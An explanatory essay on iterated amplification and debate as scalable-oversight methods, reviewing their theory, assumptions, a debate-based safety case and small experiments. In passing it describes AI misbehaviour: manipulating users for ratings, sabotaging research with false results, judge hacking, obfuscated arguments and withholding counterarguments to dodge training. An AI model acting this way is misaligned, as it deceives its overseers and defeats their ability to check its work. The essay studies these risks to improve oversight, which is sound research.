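# What small experiments with amplification and debate show about the gap between theory and practice

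## Amplification and debate in theory, and what the theory assumes

Iterated amplification and debate are two proposals for training AI systems on questions whose answers their human supervisors cannot check. Researchers at OpenAI published both in 2018. Each proposal comes with an argument that an ideal version of it would give correct answers to questions far beyond the supervisor's own ability. Nobody can build the ideal version, only train a model to approximate it, so experiments are needed to find out how much of the argument still holds for the approximation.

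### Supervising answers that no one can check

A machine-learning system improves using a training signal, which measures how good each of its outputs was. In a board game, the rules supply the signal. For driving a car or labelling photographs, a person can supply it by demonstrating the task or rating the system's attempts. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) addresses tasks "beyond human scale", such as setting economic policy or designing a city's transit system. One person cannot do such work well or take in enough of it to grade it. Judging a transit system by its results would mean waiting ten years for each data point. Grading by a convenient proxy, such as users' reported satisfaction, gives the system an incentive to get high ratings by manipulating the users.

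Researchers call this the problem of scalable oversight. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) give a current example, an AI agent that carries out a whole social science research project. The agent could compute hundreds of statistics for different subgroups and build its paper around the most surprising one. Someone who grades only the finished paper would have a hard time noticing this.

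### Iterated amplification

In iterated amplification, a model learns to imitate an overseer who is helped by copies of that model, and the procedure repeats as the model improves. Christiano and colleagues call the overseer H and the model X. In each round, H receives a question and asks a subquestion, which a copy of X answers. H reads the answer before asking the next subquestion, and after a fixed number of them combines what it has learned into an answer to the original question. In the distillation step, X is trained to produce that answer directly from the original question. To save human time, a second model learns to imitate H's part and generates training examples in H's place.

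To compare two designs for the transit system, H might ask which one serves more people and which one costs more. When the cost question comes up in training, H splits it into construction and upkeep. At the start X answers at random, so H is effectively working alone, and X learns to answer only the easy questions that H can answer unaided. Once X can answer those, H can use its help to answer slightly harder ones, which X then learns, and so on.

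If distillation were perfect, X would answer as H would alone after one round. After two rounds, it would answer as H would with assistants as good as H, and after three, those assistants would have assistants of their own. In the limit, X would give the answer of a tree of overseers consulting one another, an ideal that researchers call HCH, for "humans consulting HCH". If each overseer asks five subquestions, the tenth level below the top has nearly ten million overseers. The trained model has to match the tree's answers but not the way the tree reaches them. Those answers may still be wrong, since each overseer sees only a small piece of the problem.

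### Debate

In debate, two AI systems argue before a weaker judge, and training rewards the one the judge picks. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) sets out the rules. Both debaters see a question and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit, and the judge then picks a winner. The game is zero-sum. After training, a system can answer questions directly, without a debate.

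Suppose the question is where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes two weeks. A full comparison of the two places would branch into many other topics, such as weather and beaches. The debate follows only the branch on which the debaters think they can win, and strong play along that branch is evidence about the whole tree of arguments. Irving and colleagues base the scheme on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, the best strategy is to tell the truth, and self-play, the kind of training that produced superhuman Go programs, might find that strategy.

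The theoretical support for amplification and debate comes from computational complexity, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. The theory models the human judge as a program that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. The problems that such a program can solve alone form the class P. If one AI of unlimited computational power gives the program a solution to check, the program can also solve the problems in NP, whose solutions are quick to verify. This setup corresponds to a person judging a system's answers directly.

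Adding an opponent lets the judge settle harder questions. With one statement x from Alice and one reply y from Bob, the judge can settle any question of the form "is there an x such that, for every y, the judge accepts?" Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every". If the number of turns may grow polynomially with the length of the question, optimal play settles every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Examples include perfect play in Go with a limit on turns and running a deterministic simulation for exponentially many steps. Irving and colleagues call this an analogy and do not expect practical systems to reach the whole of PSPACE. They also note that PSPACE can be described as recursion to polynomial depth, which fits amplification's tree. In theory, the two methods should therefore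 be about equally powerful.

They illustrate the mechanism by counting prime numbers. For example, Alice might claim that there are seven primes below 16, when there are six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). The rules require her to give a separate count for each half of the range, and since these counts must add up to seven, at least one of them is false. Bob identifies a false count, and she has to split that one in the same way.

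| Range in dispute | Alice's count | Her split | True split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 15 | 7 | 4 and 3 | 4 and 2 |
| 8 to 15 | 3 | 1 and 2 | 1 and 1 |
| 12 to 15 | 2 | 1 and 1 | 1 and 0 |
| 14 to 15 | 1 | 0 and 1 | 0 and 0 |

Alice is now committed to the claim that 15 is prime. The judge sees that 15 is 3 times 5, so Alice loses. Apart from that check, the judge has done only four small additions. Doubling the range adds one challenge, so a dispute over the first trillion numbers takes about 40 challenges. If Alice had given the true count, Bob would have had no false half to name.

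The same narrowing could happen in ordinary language. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues imagine a dispute over a large software change. It narrows to what one function returns, then to how one library behaves, and finally to which version of that library is running, which a person can look up.

In consultancy, the comparison case for debate, one AI argues to a judge for one answer and takes the judge's questions, with no opponent. Michael and colleagues introduced it in 2023, according to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026). Experimenters can compare it with debate to see what the opponent contributes.

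### Seven assumptions

The approximation gap is the difference between what a scheme guarantees in its ideal form and what a trained version achieves. The gap is small only if seven assumptions hold, each of which supports a different step.

Amplification depends most on the *decomposition assumption*, that hard questions can be split into pieces small enough for the overseer to answer or check. If a question can't be split, H and the copies together do no better than one copy alone, and amplification can't progress to harder questions. Christiano and colleagues point out that the split need not be efficient, because X can still learn from a team that does 10 percent better than a single copy. Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, doubted that even this small gain is possible for deep ideas. He pictured a long series of agents who each live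 for one day and can get as far as algebra, and asked how they would ever invent an advanced technique from calculus unless they were blindly operating a machine that none of them understood. In that case, their good intentions would not carry over to the machine. Christiano answered that they disagreed about how far thinking can be decomposed, and that he hoped to settle the question by finding simple tasks to test it on. Debate also needs the assumption, because a chain of challenges has to end in something the judge can check.

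The induction that leads to the ideal tree also needs the *distillation assumption*, which is that the trained model copies the amplified overseer closely enough that errors do not build up over the rounds. Suppose H asks five subquestions and needs all five answers to be right, and X gets 1 percent of the easiest questions wrong, with independent errors. The next level up then fails about 5 percent of the time, the level above that 22 percent, and the one after that 72 percent, even if training adds no mistakes. An overseer who cross-checks answers can slow this down, but nothing in the scheme ensures it. Yudkowsky raised the same worry about values. A perfect copy of a decent person is as decent as the original, but he saw no reason to think this guarantee weakens slowly as the copy gets worse. He also thought it was harder to imitate someone exactly than to outperform them, just as imitating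 a great Go player's style well enough to fool scholars is harder than beating him. Christiano agreed that perfect imitation was implausible and said his approach did not depend on it.

The PSPACE theorem holds for a judge who never errs. The *judge assumption* is slightly weaker and requires only that the judge answer the small questions that reach them correctly, or err only at random. If the judge believes that 91 (7 × 13) is prime, as many people would at a glance, Alice can claim that there are 32 primes below 128 instead of 31 and put her one lie at 91. Bob loses even if he traces the lie to 91 without a mistake. Being right about every other number doesn't help the judge, because Alice chooses where to lie. Debaters trained to win verdicts will tend to find such errors. Learning to win by exploiting the judge's errors instead of by being right is called judge hacking.

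In theory, a few wrong verdicts from the judge can cause many more mistakes. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) prove in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* that, for some problems, the best learner makes at most d mistakes with a faultless judge, but k wrong verdicts force a number of mistakes that grows in proportion to d times k. In standard online learning, the long-run damage stays close to k. The proof lets the wrong verdicts come at the worst possible moments, so purely random errors may still average out, but systematic errors remain a concern. The judge can also go wrong without hearing anything false. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) separates honesty about the claim under assessment from the safety of the whole exchange, because the framing of true evidence can shape how people read it.

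In the prime-counting game, Bob has to know which half contains the lie, and he does because the theorem gives him unlimited computing power. Li and colleagues observe that for realistic debaters, finding the flawed piece may be far harder than making up the split. If one half is false at every level and Bob can only guess, his chance of reaching the lie in a 40-step debate is about one in a trillion. Debate between realistic debaters therefore relies on the *honest-advantage assumption*, that an honest debater can beat a dishonest one without needing much more computing power. This assumption fails when Alice produces an obfuscated argument, which is a false argument split into steps so that a flaw certainly exists but neither debater can find it.

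Theorists have partly fixed this problem. In the protocol of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, Bob assigns a probability to each of Alice's subclaims instead of looking for the flaw, and Alice must show which of his probabilities are wrong. If neither of them can locate the problem, Bob wins. The protocol requires arguments to be stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims must not change the conclusion much. It therefore rejects true arguments that are unstable along with false ones. The bound on Bob's extra computation also contains a factor of 2 to the power 3q, where q is the number of subclaims in each step. With ten subclaims, that factor is about a billion, so the guarantee is useful only when each step has a handful of subclaims.

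Li and colleagues illustrate the condition with a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Alice says that 66 of 99 published papers support some claim, which counts as true if a majority do. If the claim is false, she is wrong about at least 17 of the 66, so Bob has a better than one in four chance of finding an error by picking one at random. Had she said 50 of 99, a single error could make the claim false, and Bob would have to check all 50. The rules therefore let him object that her argument is too sensitive, in which case she loses immediately. With five levels of reasoning like the 66-paper case, the full tree has about 9.5 billion endpoints, yet one debate exposes a false claim with a probability of at least 1 in 1,024.

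They also prove that no protocol for this class can do substantially better while it treats human judgment as a black box, which it can query but not inspect. Prime counting is an unfavorable case because one false half makes the whole count false at every level, so random sampling saves nothing over checking every number. The textbook demonstration of debate's power works only if Bob can find the lie himself.

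The theory also makes a *play assumption*, that training brings the debaters close to the best strategies of the game. It needs this because a guarantee about optimal play implies little about players who are merely good. Irving and colleagues describe one way the assumption could fail. Both debaters learn honesty and forget how to refute lies because they no longer meet any, and then one of them goes back to lying and wins for a while. Lechner and colleagues object that earlier theory mostly analysed the game for a judge whose standards the debaters already know, and left out the learning. They construct cases in which opposed debaters never learn the right answers, although cooperating debaters would after a fixed number of mistakes.

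Getting "close" to equilibrium can also be a strict requirement. Suppose an argument is five levels deep and has the same stability value, 4, as the literature example. The equilibrium theorem of Brown-Cohen and colleagues then guarantees 95 percent correct answers only if neither debater could gain more than about two millionths of a point by changing strategy, in a game whose payoffs run from −1 to 1. Training may do well without meeting that standard, but the theorem would not guarantee that result.

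The PSPACE result allows an unlimited gap in ability between debaters and judge. The gap does no harm there because the last step is something like checking a single number, but it might do harm when the judge is a person. The *ability-gap assumption* is that the scheme still works when the judge is far less capable than the systems being judged. Irving and colleagues imagine a dispute over a proof thousands of pages long that comes down to one inference, stated in words the judge has never seen. The judge may be able to verify the logic without knowing the words, or may miss a flaw that a debater has hidden. They leave which would happen as an empirical question. In amplification, the corresponding weak point is H, who must keep choosing useful subquestions and combining answers from copies of X that have come to know much more than H does. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*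 (2026) cites work by Engels and colleagues that treats the chance of successful oversight as a function of the gap. That approach seems right, since success at a small gap is weak evidence about a large one.

The last assumption is the *transfer assumption*, that what holds on the tested tasks also holds in real use and on questions whose answers nobody can check. The guarantee of Brown-Cohen and colleagues holds only on average over a fixed distribution of questions, and lapses when that distribution changes. The protocol of Li and colleagues covers each question individually, but only questions with a suitable decomposition. Experimenters face a harder problem. They must know the correct answer to score a response, so they pick questions that somebody could already answer, where the method is least necessary. Christiano and colleagues list this among the simplifications in their own toy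 experiments.

### The conditions in a debate-based safety case

More recent authors have stated such conditions explicitly. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), most of them at the UK government's AI Security Institute, drafted one for a hypothetical AI agent that does research inside an AI company. The agent works in an offline data centre for perhaps 12 hours at a time and sends back something like a research paper. The worry is that it might sabotage the research, for instance by reporting false results.

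Their argument has four parts: training has made the agent good at the debate game, an agent that is good at the game is mostly honest, the agent will stay that honest in use, and the setting can tolerate the remaining errors.

The opening claim states the play assumption in more detail. Buhl and colleagues want evidence that training has converged and that it has found the best strategies. For the second point, they offer a result about games small enough to write out as a table, but concede that debate is not such a game. They also need what they call exploration guarantees. A model might avoid some high-scoring strategies, for example by withholding a counterargument to keep people from learning about it, and training cannot reinforce strategies the model never tries. No one knows how to rule this out, and they call it a major gap.

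To argue that good play leads to honesty, they compare debate with a process they label M, which would build every possible argument and counterargument and put every endpoint before a judge. M is debate's counterpart to the tree of overseers, and just as impractical to run. Debate has to reproduce M's answers with far less computation, which it cannot do if obfuscated arguments win. M's answers also have to be mostly true, which takes good human judgment. They argue that random errors should average out during training, so only systematic ones matter, and they expect good human input to be among the hardest parts to secure. The answers must also survive small perturbations, which is the stability condition again, and their diagram leaves the space for evidence of this blank. They also worry about M's structure. A researcher's sense of which project is promising may be sound but impossible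 to defend step by step, while a false conclusion might pass if a debater quietly uses one word in two senses in different branches.

The remaining claims address transfer, partly by avoiding the need for it. Developers would keep running debates and retraining the agent throughout its use, so that it never strays far from what training covered, and they would use it only where a few bad actions cannot do great harm. The authors limit the ability gap by assuming that the system is not extremely superhuman.

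Buhl and colleagues conclude that the argument is not strong with current techniques, and some of that caution has since proved justified. They were relying on a protocol by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, then still unpublished, to defeat obfuscated arguments. The way an early version of that paper defined stability led to an error in its main theorem, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues corrected in a July 2026 revision. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) argues more broadly that safety cases of this kind take their name from older safety-critical industries but neglect a central part of the practice there, which is to track and reduce hazards over a system's whole life. In their sketch, Buhl and colleagues do at least set out what experimenters should find out: whether training reliably reaches equilibrium, whether obfuscated arguments appear as predicted, and how often people judge wrongly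 in fields where someone can check their judgments.

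## Amplification on five algorithmic tasks, 2018

The first experiments with amplification appeared in the paper that proposed it. Christiano and colleagues wanted to know whether the training loop works at all. The model learns from a teacher that is partly the model itself, so its training target changes as it learns, and no outside score corrects it if it drifts. They chose problems with known answers so that they could measure any drift, and wrote a short program to stand in for the human overseer. OpenAI's announcement, *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), called the problems "simple toy algorithmic domains".

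### The five tasks

In each task, the model X receives a context, a set of facts such as the edges of a graph, and answers questions about it. The context grows from size 8 to size 64 during training. The overseer H never sees the whole context, but it can ask X subquestions. It can also ask "primitive" questions, each of which looks up a single fact and is always answered correctly.

| Task | Context at full size | Question | How H splits it |
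|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powers | A permutation of 64 elements | Where does x end up after k applications? | Ask about half as many applications, twice in a row |
| Sequential assignments | A table for a function f, and 64 definitions such as x := 3 or x := f(y, z) | What is the value of x? | Look up the definition, ask for y and z, look up f(y, z) |
| Wildcard sums | A function that gives −1, 0 or 1 for every string of six bits | What is the total over all strings matching a pattern such as 0\*\*1\*\*? | Replace the first star by 0, then by 1, and add the two totals |
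| Shortest paths | A directed graph with 64 vertices and 128 edges | How far is it from x to y? | Ask for the first vertex on the path, ask for the distance from there, add 1 |
| Union-find | 64 vertices in 8 separate trees, each with one labelled vertex | Which label belongs to x's tree? | Ask for a vertex on the way to the label, then ask the same question about that vertex |

In the first three tasks, H splits each question into smaller ones until only lookups remain. In the shortest-path task, H instead asks X the same question it is trying to answer, which is to find the first vertex on the path from x to y. H gets a second candidate by asking X again or by taking a random neighbour of x, discards any candidate that is not next to x, and keeps the one closer to y. (The appendix has H measure the distance to one of the candidates, which must be a mistake.) X's suggestions are random at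 first, but even a rough comparison of two candidates is better than picking one at random, so H's choice is slightly better than X's own, and X learns from it. The union-find decomposition uses similar ideas.

Followed all the way down, none of these decompositions would make an efficient program. They serve only to generate training data.

### Four processes at once

Training runs four processes in parallel. The first samples questions, has H answer them with X's help, and records every subquestion, reply and final answer. The second trains another model, H′, to predict H's decisions from those records. The third has H′ answer far more questions with X's help, and the fourth trains X to give those answers directly.

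H′ only has to learn how to choose the next subquestion and how to combine the replies. For permutation powers, this amounts to halving a number and copying an element. Like H, H′ never sees the whole context. It has to keep learning throughout the run because the replies change from near-gibberish to mostly correct as X improves. When the replies contradict each other or don't determine an answer, H answers with a question mark.

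Christiano and colleagues also had H′ consult an average of X's versions over about the last 1,000 training batches, because early trials suggested that this made training more stable. They enlarged the contexts only when X could reproduce at least 85 percent of the answers in its training set. This rule doesn't require true answers, because it measures how often X agrees with the answers H′ produced with X's help. Training on correct labels also needs a curriculum that starts with small contexts, because the tasks otherwise take unreasonably long to learn.

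### A permutation applied 64 times

Write σ for the permutation and σᵏ(x) for the place where x ends up after k applications. The appendix gives this rule for even powers:

σ²ᵏ(x) = σᵏ(σᵏ(x))

For odd powers, H looks up one more application at the end. The experiment used powers from 2 to 63, so 64 is just outside that range, but it makes the simplest example because it halves evenly.

Take a permutation of eight elements that sends 1 to 4, 4 to 7, 7 to 2, 2 to 6 and 6 back to 1, and shuffles the other three among themselves. To find σ⁶⁴(1), H asks X for σ³²(1), and X replies 7. H then asks for σ³²(7), and X replies 6. H's answer is 6. The work stops there, because H performs only one split per question. X can answer the two subquestions because it learned them earlier, from splits one level down:

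| Question about element 1 | First subanswer | Second subanswer, which is the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 2 applications | σ(1) = 4 | σ(4) = 7 |
| 4 applications | σ²(1) = 7 | σ²(7) = 6 |
| 8 applications | σ⁴(1) = 6 | σ⁴(6) = 2 |
| 16 applications | σ⁸(1) = 2 | σ⁸(2) = 4 |
| 32 applications | σ¹⁶(1) = 4 | σ¹⁶(4) = 7 |
| 64 applications | σ³²(1) = 7 | σ³²(7) = 6 |

H can do the top row alone, with two lookups. Every other row depends on X having learned the row above it for all the elements, not just for 1. Five applications bring 1 back to where it started, so 64 applications give the same result as 4, and the answer can also be found by following 1, 4, 7, 2, 6. Nothing in the training prevents X from learning a shortcut like this, although H never mentions cycles.

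### The comparison with true answers

Christiano and colleagues compared amplification with ordinary supervised learning, in which the same kind of model trains on correct answers. This is a demanding comparison because amplification is designed to work without correct answers. Amplification solved all five tasks, with what they called "at worst a modest slowdown" in training steps. They present the results as learning curves, without a table of final accuracies.

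Supervised learning needed tens of millions of labelled examples. The overseer program answered 6,000 queries for sequential assignments, 7,000 for permutation powers, 10,000 for wildcard sums, 20,000 for union-find and 24,000 for shortest paths. The main text rounds these figures to tens of thousands. By either count, the overseer did hundreds of times less work than a labeller would have, because H′ and X produced the answers. X itself learned from no less data. Near the end of a run, each batch held 50 contexts with 64 or 128 questions each, and a run lasted 100,000 to 200,000 batches.

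Generating the training answers roughly doubled the computation per question. H′ and X had to run between 3 and 10 times to generate one answer, but X trained on each answer about 10 times before discarding it, so generating and learning took about the same amount of computation. A parallel worker generated the answers, which kept the elapsed time the same. Asking many questions about one context also sped up training by a factor of about ten, because X had to process the context only once.

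Amplification saves overseer time only if decomposing a task is much simpler than solving it, as it clearly is when decomposing means halving an exponent. Christiano and colleagues expected realistic tasks to need far more examples of decomposition, and thought that modelling a human overseer might require a good language model. They still expected decomposing to be easier to learn than solving.

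### How errors can compound

Errors grow from level to level even if training adds no mistakes of its own. To include the ones it does add, let e(j) be X's error rate on questions j levels above the simplest ones, and suppose that an answer at each level needs two correct subanswers from the level below. The chance that at least one subanswer is wrong is at most 2e(j−1). Each level also adds a fresh error d, because H′ sometimes splits or combines wrongly and X imitates imperfectly. An upper bound on the error is therefore

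e(j) = 2e(j−1) + d

Adding d to both sides gives e(j) + d = 2(e(j−1) + d), so e + d doubles at every level. If the simplest questions already have error d, the bound rises from d to 3d, 7d, 15d, 31d, 63d and, at the sixth level, 127d. If each level adds 0.1 percent of new error, the bound at the sixth level is 12.7 percent. If each level adds 1 percent, the bound exceeds 100 percent and no longer limits the error.

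The error is slightly lower in the 2018 tasks because the lowest level consists of lookups that never fail. It starts at zero and reaches 63d after six levels, or 6.3 percent in the same example. A wildcard pattern with six stars is six levels deep. The largest permutation power in the experiment, 63, is five levels deep, which gives an error of 31d.

For permutations, the bound is close to the real error rate. A permutation sends different elements to different places, so a single wrong subanswer always makes the result wrong, and the result can survive mistakes only if two of them cancel. In the other tasks, wrong subanswers can more easily give the right result by chance. Two wrong wildcard totals can add up to the right sum, and f(y, z) may have the same value for a wrong y as for the right one.

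An appendix plots accuracy on permutation powers separately for each depth, and the results follow the pattern that the recurrence predicts. X is always somewhat less accurate than the assisted system it imitates, and the assisted system at each depth is slightly less accurate than X one level down. Errors therefore travel upward, and the good overall results mean that each level added very few. To get powers between 32 and 63 right 95 percent of the time, for instance, X and H′ together could add only about 0.16 percent error per level. Networks can reach that precision when there is an exact rule to find, but for judgments about transit systems it is hard to imagine measuring an error that small, let alone achieving it.

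Continued retraining probably helped too. The derivation seems to describe a series of frozen generations, in which each model inherits its predecessor's errors. In the experiment, a single network learned all depths together, from answers that the current system kept regenerating. Once X corrects a mistake about 4 applications, its next training answers about 8 applications improve too. The doubling from level to level remains, but d can keep falling as long as training continues. The mix of questions also helped, since a fifth of the permutation questions came from each depth and X therefore kept training on the easy ones. Christiano and colleagues did not run a version with frozen generations, so we can only guess how much the retraining mattered. It could not have repaired a systematic fault in the overseer, because every new batch of answers would contain the same fault.

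### What the experiments assumed

Christiano and colleagues list four simplifications. The first is that they replaced the human with a hand-coded algorithm. This takes the decomposition assumption for granted, because they picked problems they already knew how to split. They state that the results shed no light on whether people can split interesting real problems. The substitution also takes for granted the part of the judge assumption that applies to amplification, since the algorithm never misread a reply and its lookups never failed. A tired or mistaken overseer would have introduced the kind of error that retraining preserves.

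The second simplification was to use tasks where an algorithm can compute the true answers, so the experiments don't test the transfer assumption. On questions without known answers, researchers could measure only the agreement between X and its assisted version, so a run that went wrong might produce much the same curves as one that went well.

The third concerns how X learns. In these experiments, X copied the assisted system's answers. For many important applications, the researchers expected instead to train a reward function on the assisted system's judgments and then train X to score highly on it. The experiments therefore tested the distillation assumption in its milder form. Imitation is milder because copying a slightly wrong answer makes a model only slightly wrong, while maximizing a slightly wrong reward gives it an incentive to seek out the places where the reward is most wrong.

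Finally, the experimenters could write down a suitable distribution of questions in advance. X must train on every kind of subquestion that H will ask, as well as on the questions people care about, or H will rely on answers X was never trained to give. Both distillation and transfer depend on this coverage. In the permutation task, the subquestions are about smaller powers of the permutation. For the transit system, they would include questions about land prices and commuters' habits, and the designer would have to foresee them.

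The set-up also bypassed the ability-gap assumption, which is not on the list. X learned to solve problems that H could not solve alone, but a rule always determined H's next move, so H did not need to understand anything X had learned. The experiments therefore tested only the distillation assumption, under good conditions, and it held.

### Later loops with language models

Evans, Saunders and Stuhlmüller (2019), in *Machine Learning Projects for Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, proposed follow-ups on high-school mathematics and on predicting the internal steps of computer programs. As of late 2026, no one appears to have published the obvious larger experiment, which would run the full loop for many rounds on open-ended questions with a language model as X. Researchers have studied the splitting step on its own, with people and with models, and several groups have built loops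 that keep the distillation but change or drop the overseer.

The experiment closest to the original is on addition. Zhang and Parkes (2023), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning is a Policy Improvement Operator*, used a 582-million-parameter version of ByT5, a language model that reads text one byte at a time. The model learned two skills from correct examples of up to six digits: "slow" addition, which adds the last digits and writes out the shorter problem that remains, and "fast" addition, which states the sum outright. From seven digits on, the model produced all its own training data. It simplified each new problem between one and five times, guessed the rest after each simplification, and took a majority vote over the five guesses. It did this for both a + b and b + a, and dropped the problem if the results differed. It then trained on the surviving answers as fast addition and moved on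 to numbers one digit longer.

After 22 rounds the model could add numbers of up to 29 digits with at least 98 percent accuracy. Accuracy fell to 88 percent at 30 digits, 52 percent at 32 and 2 percent at 34. The loop had stopped because the model failed to complete the 29-digit round, which Zhang and Parkes attribute to accumulated errors, a process they call error avalanching. They report that without the consistency checks, this process ruins the model within a few rounds.

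Surviving 22 rounds is less surprising once the error recurrence is adapted to the task. Each addition problem leaves only one smaller problem, so the error follows e(j) = e(j−1) + d and grows linearly. At 0.1 percent per level, it reaches about 2 percent after 22 levels. With two subquestions per level, the error bound would have passed 100 percent at the ninth level. A long run on a task with one subproblem per level is therefore weak evidence about tasks that branch, which include most questions that people would want to decompose.

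The recurrence also treats d as constant, and later measurements show that it is not. Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, trained small models on their own answers to steadily harder problems, with no decomposition by an overseer. In addition, with the numbers written backwards to make carrying easier, a model went from 16 digits to 100 without any checks on its answers. In multiplication, a model that started with 5-digit by 5-digit problems got only 13.7 percent of 6-by-6 problems right after seven rounds. Lee and colleagues then trained five models separately and kept an answer only if at least four agreed. On 5-by-6 problems, the average model was right 31 percent of the time, but 93.3 percent of the answers kept by the vote were correct. With the vote and a rule that discarded suspiciously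 short answers, the models reached nearly perfect accuracy on 9-by-9 multiplication.

The researchers also planted errors in the training data. The models tolerated them up to a threshold, after which accuracy crashed. Realistic mistakes, such as dropped digits and digits off by one, did more damage than random numbers. This fits the worry about systematic errors, which a vote can't remove when most of the models share them.

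They found that when a model was retrained on answers it had previously got wrong, it became less accurate on those examples with each round. Their loop saves and reuses the answers from every round, whereas the 2018 loop discarded each answer after about ten uses and generated new ones. If continued retraining does limit compounding, regenerating the answers is probably the important difference between the two loops.

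Other recent systems get their reliability from outside the loop. *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (2025) more than doubled the planning performance of Qwen3 4B, a small open model from Alibaba, within five generations, but it discarded every plan that failed to solve its task. *D-CORE* (2026) has a model split tool-use requests into subtasks and learn from the result, but gives the model reference solutions to help with the splitting. In *LADDER* (Simonds and Yoshiyama, 2025), a 3-billion-parameter model improved from 1 percent to 82 percent on undergraduate integrals by practising on easier variants that it wrote itself. These variants were exercises, though, and their solutions were not part of the answer to the original integral.

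*SeOPD* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, September 2026) describes a method that uses a model's step-by-step reasoning to train the same model's direct answers, without external answers. On science questions, the method raised the accuracy of Qwen3 8B's direct answers from 47.5 to 60.6 percent. A rival method that trained the same model with the true answers reached 73.9 percent, so the method without labels achieved about half of the available gain. In 2018, by contrast, amplification came close to matching training on true answers. Chen and colleagues also found that unless they kept the reasoning close to that of the original model, the model gradually stopped writing out its reasoning, which left nothing to distil.

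Deep Cogito has since used the name "iterated distillation and amplification" for training much larger models. *Cogito v1 Preview* (2025) introduced models of 3 to 70 billion parameters, and *Cogito v2 Preview* (2025) extended the method to 671 billion. The company uses "amplification" to mean techniques such as longer reasoning, checking answers and sampling several responses. The strong benchmark scores it reports show that distilling a model's own reasoning can be useful at scale, but it reports no error rates by round, which would show how errors build up. The releases also have no counterpart to H, the overseer. In the original scheme, the model learns which answers are good from how the overseer splits questions and weighs the replies, and the argument that the resulting model would share the overseer's aims depends on this.

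Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) partly tested Yudkowsky's worry that good values might not survive imperfect copying. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, they gave models a trait such as flattery, superstitious optimism or contempt for people, then trained a succession of models, each on its predecessor's output. The trait usually held steady or faded when every generation restarted from the original model and imitated the previous one. When those models wrote free-form documents, it grew markedly in only 12 of 270 runs. The trait grew reliably when the same weights carried over between rounds and training rewarded the model for preferring its latest outputs to the original model's. X's weights also carried over in 2018, but X imitated answers and no reward pushed it away from its starting point, so neither result settles what would happen to an overseer's values in a full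 amplification run.

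## Image-classification debate, 2018 and 2026

The 2018 paper on debate reported one experiment. Irving and colleagues wanted to test debate without natural language, because the language models of the time could not hold an argument. They had two programs dispute which digit a picture showed, using images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The debaters saw the whole picture, while the judge saw only a few of its pixels. The experiment therefore modeled the ability gap by giving the debaters more information than the judge, not better reasoning.

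### The digit game

Irving and colleagues assigned one debater the true digit and had the other lie. Both named their digits, then took turns revealing one pixel each until the judge had seen four or six. They could reveal only nonzero pixels, meaning those with some ink. The judge gave every digit a score, and the debater whose digit scored higher won.

The judge is a small neural network. The researchers trained it beforehand to recognize digits from four or six inked pixels picked at random, and then froze it. Training it together with the debaters would have required the true labels during the game, and debate is supposed to work without them.

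The debaters choose pixels by Monte Carlo tree search, without any training. The strongest Go programs of the time used the same method, but with a neural network to guide the search. Before each move, the search plays out 10,000 trial continuations, uses the judge to score the end of each one, and increasingly favors the moves that look best. The debater then reveals the pixel that the search tried most often. A digit with 150 inked pixels allows about 490 million sequences of four pixels and 10 trillion sequences of six, far more than the search can try, so the play is strong but not perfect.

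On each image, the liar tried all nine false digits in separate games and needed only one to succeed. Because the search is partly random, nine attempts gave the liar more chances to win by luck. The researchers reduced this effect by averaging three games for each lie. They also ran a harder version in which the liar named no digit in advance and won if the judge's top choice was any wrong digit.

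| Pixels | Judge's accuracy on random pixels | Honest wins, no commitment | Honest wins, liar commits first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

Suppose the picture shows a 4. If the liar has committed to 9, the honest debater only has to find pixels that favor 4 over 9, and it doesn't matter if they also fit a 6. Without the commitment, the same few pixels must rule out all nine alternatives, and the liar can wait to see which of them becomes plausible. Commitment accounts for about two thirds of the improvement over random pixels with four pixels, and about half with six.

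Commitment also made the order of play matter less. The debater who moves second has an advantage because it can answer its opponent's last pixel. With four pixels and no commitment, the honest debater won 68.4 percent of games when it moved second and 51.0 percent when it moved first. With commitment, the figures were 86.7 and 83.8 percent. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, proposed that if swapping the order changes the result a lot, the debate is probably not tracking the truth. Only the version without commitment showed this warning sign.

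The lies that still worked were mostly claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9. It was easy to pass off a 5 as an 8, or a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues blame the rule that debaters could reveal only inked pixels, which kept the honest debater from showing a blank spot where an 8 would have ink, the best proof that a digit is not an 8.

### Evidence that cannot be false

The liar can choose which pixels the judge sees but can't change their values, so the judge never has to assess whether a piece of evidence is genuine. All its mistakes come from drawing the wrong conclusion from true evidence. The experiment therefore tests whether a debater who selects true evidence to mislead can beat one who selects it to inform, which is not quite the same as testing whether lying is harder than refuting a lie.

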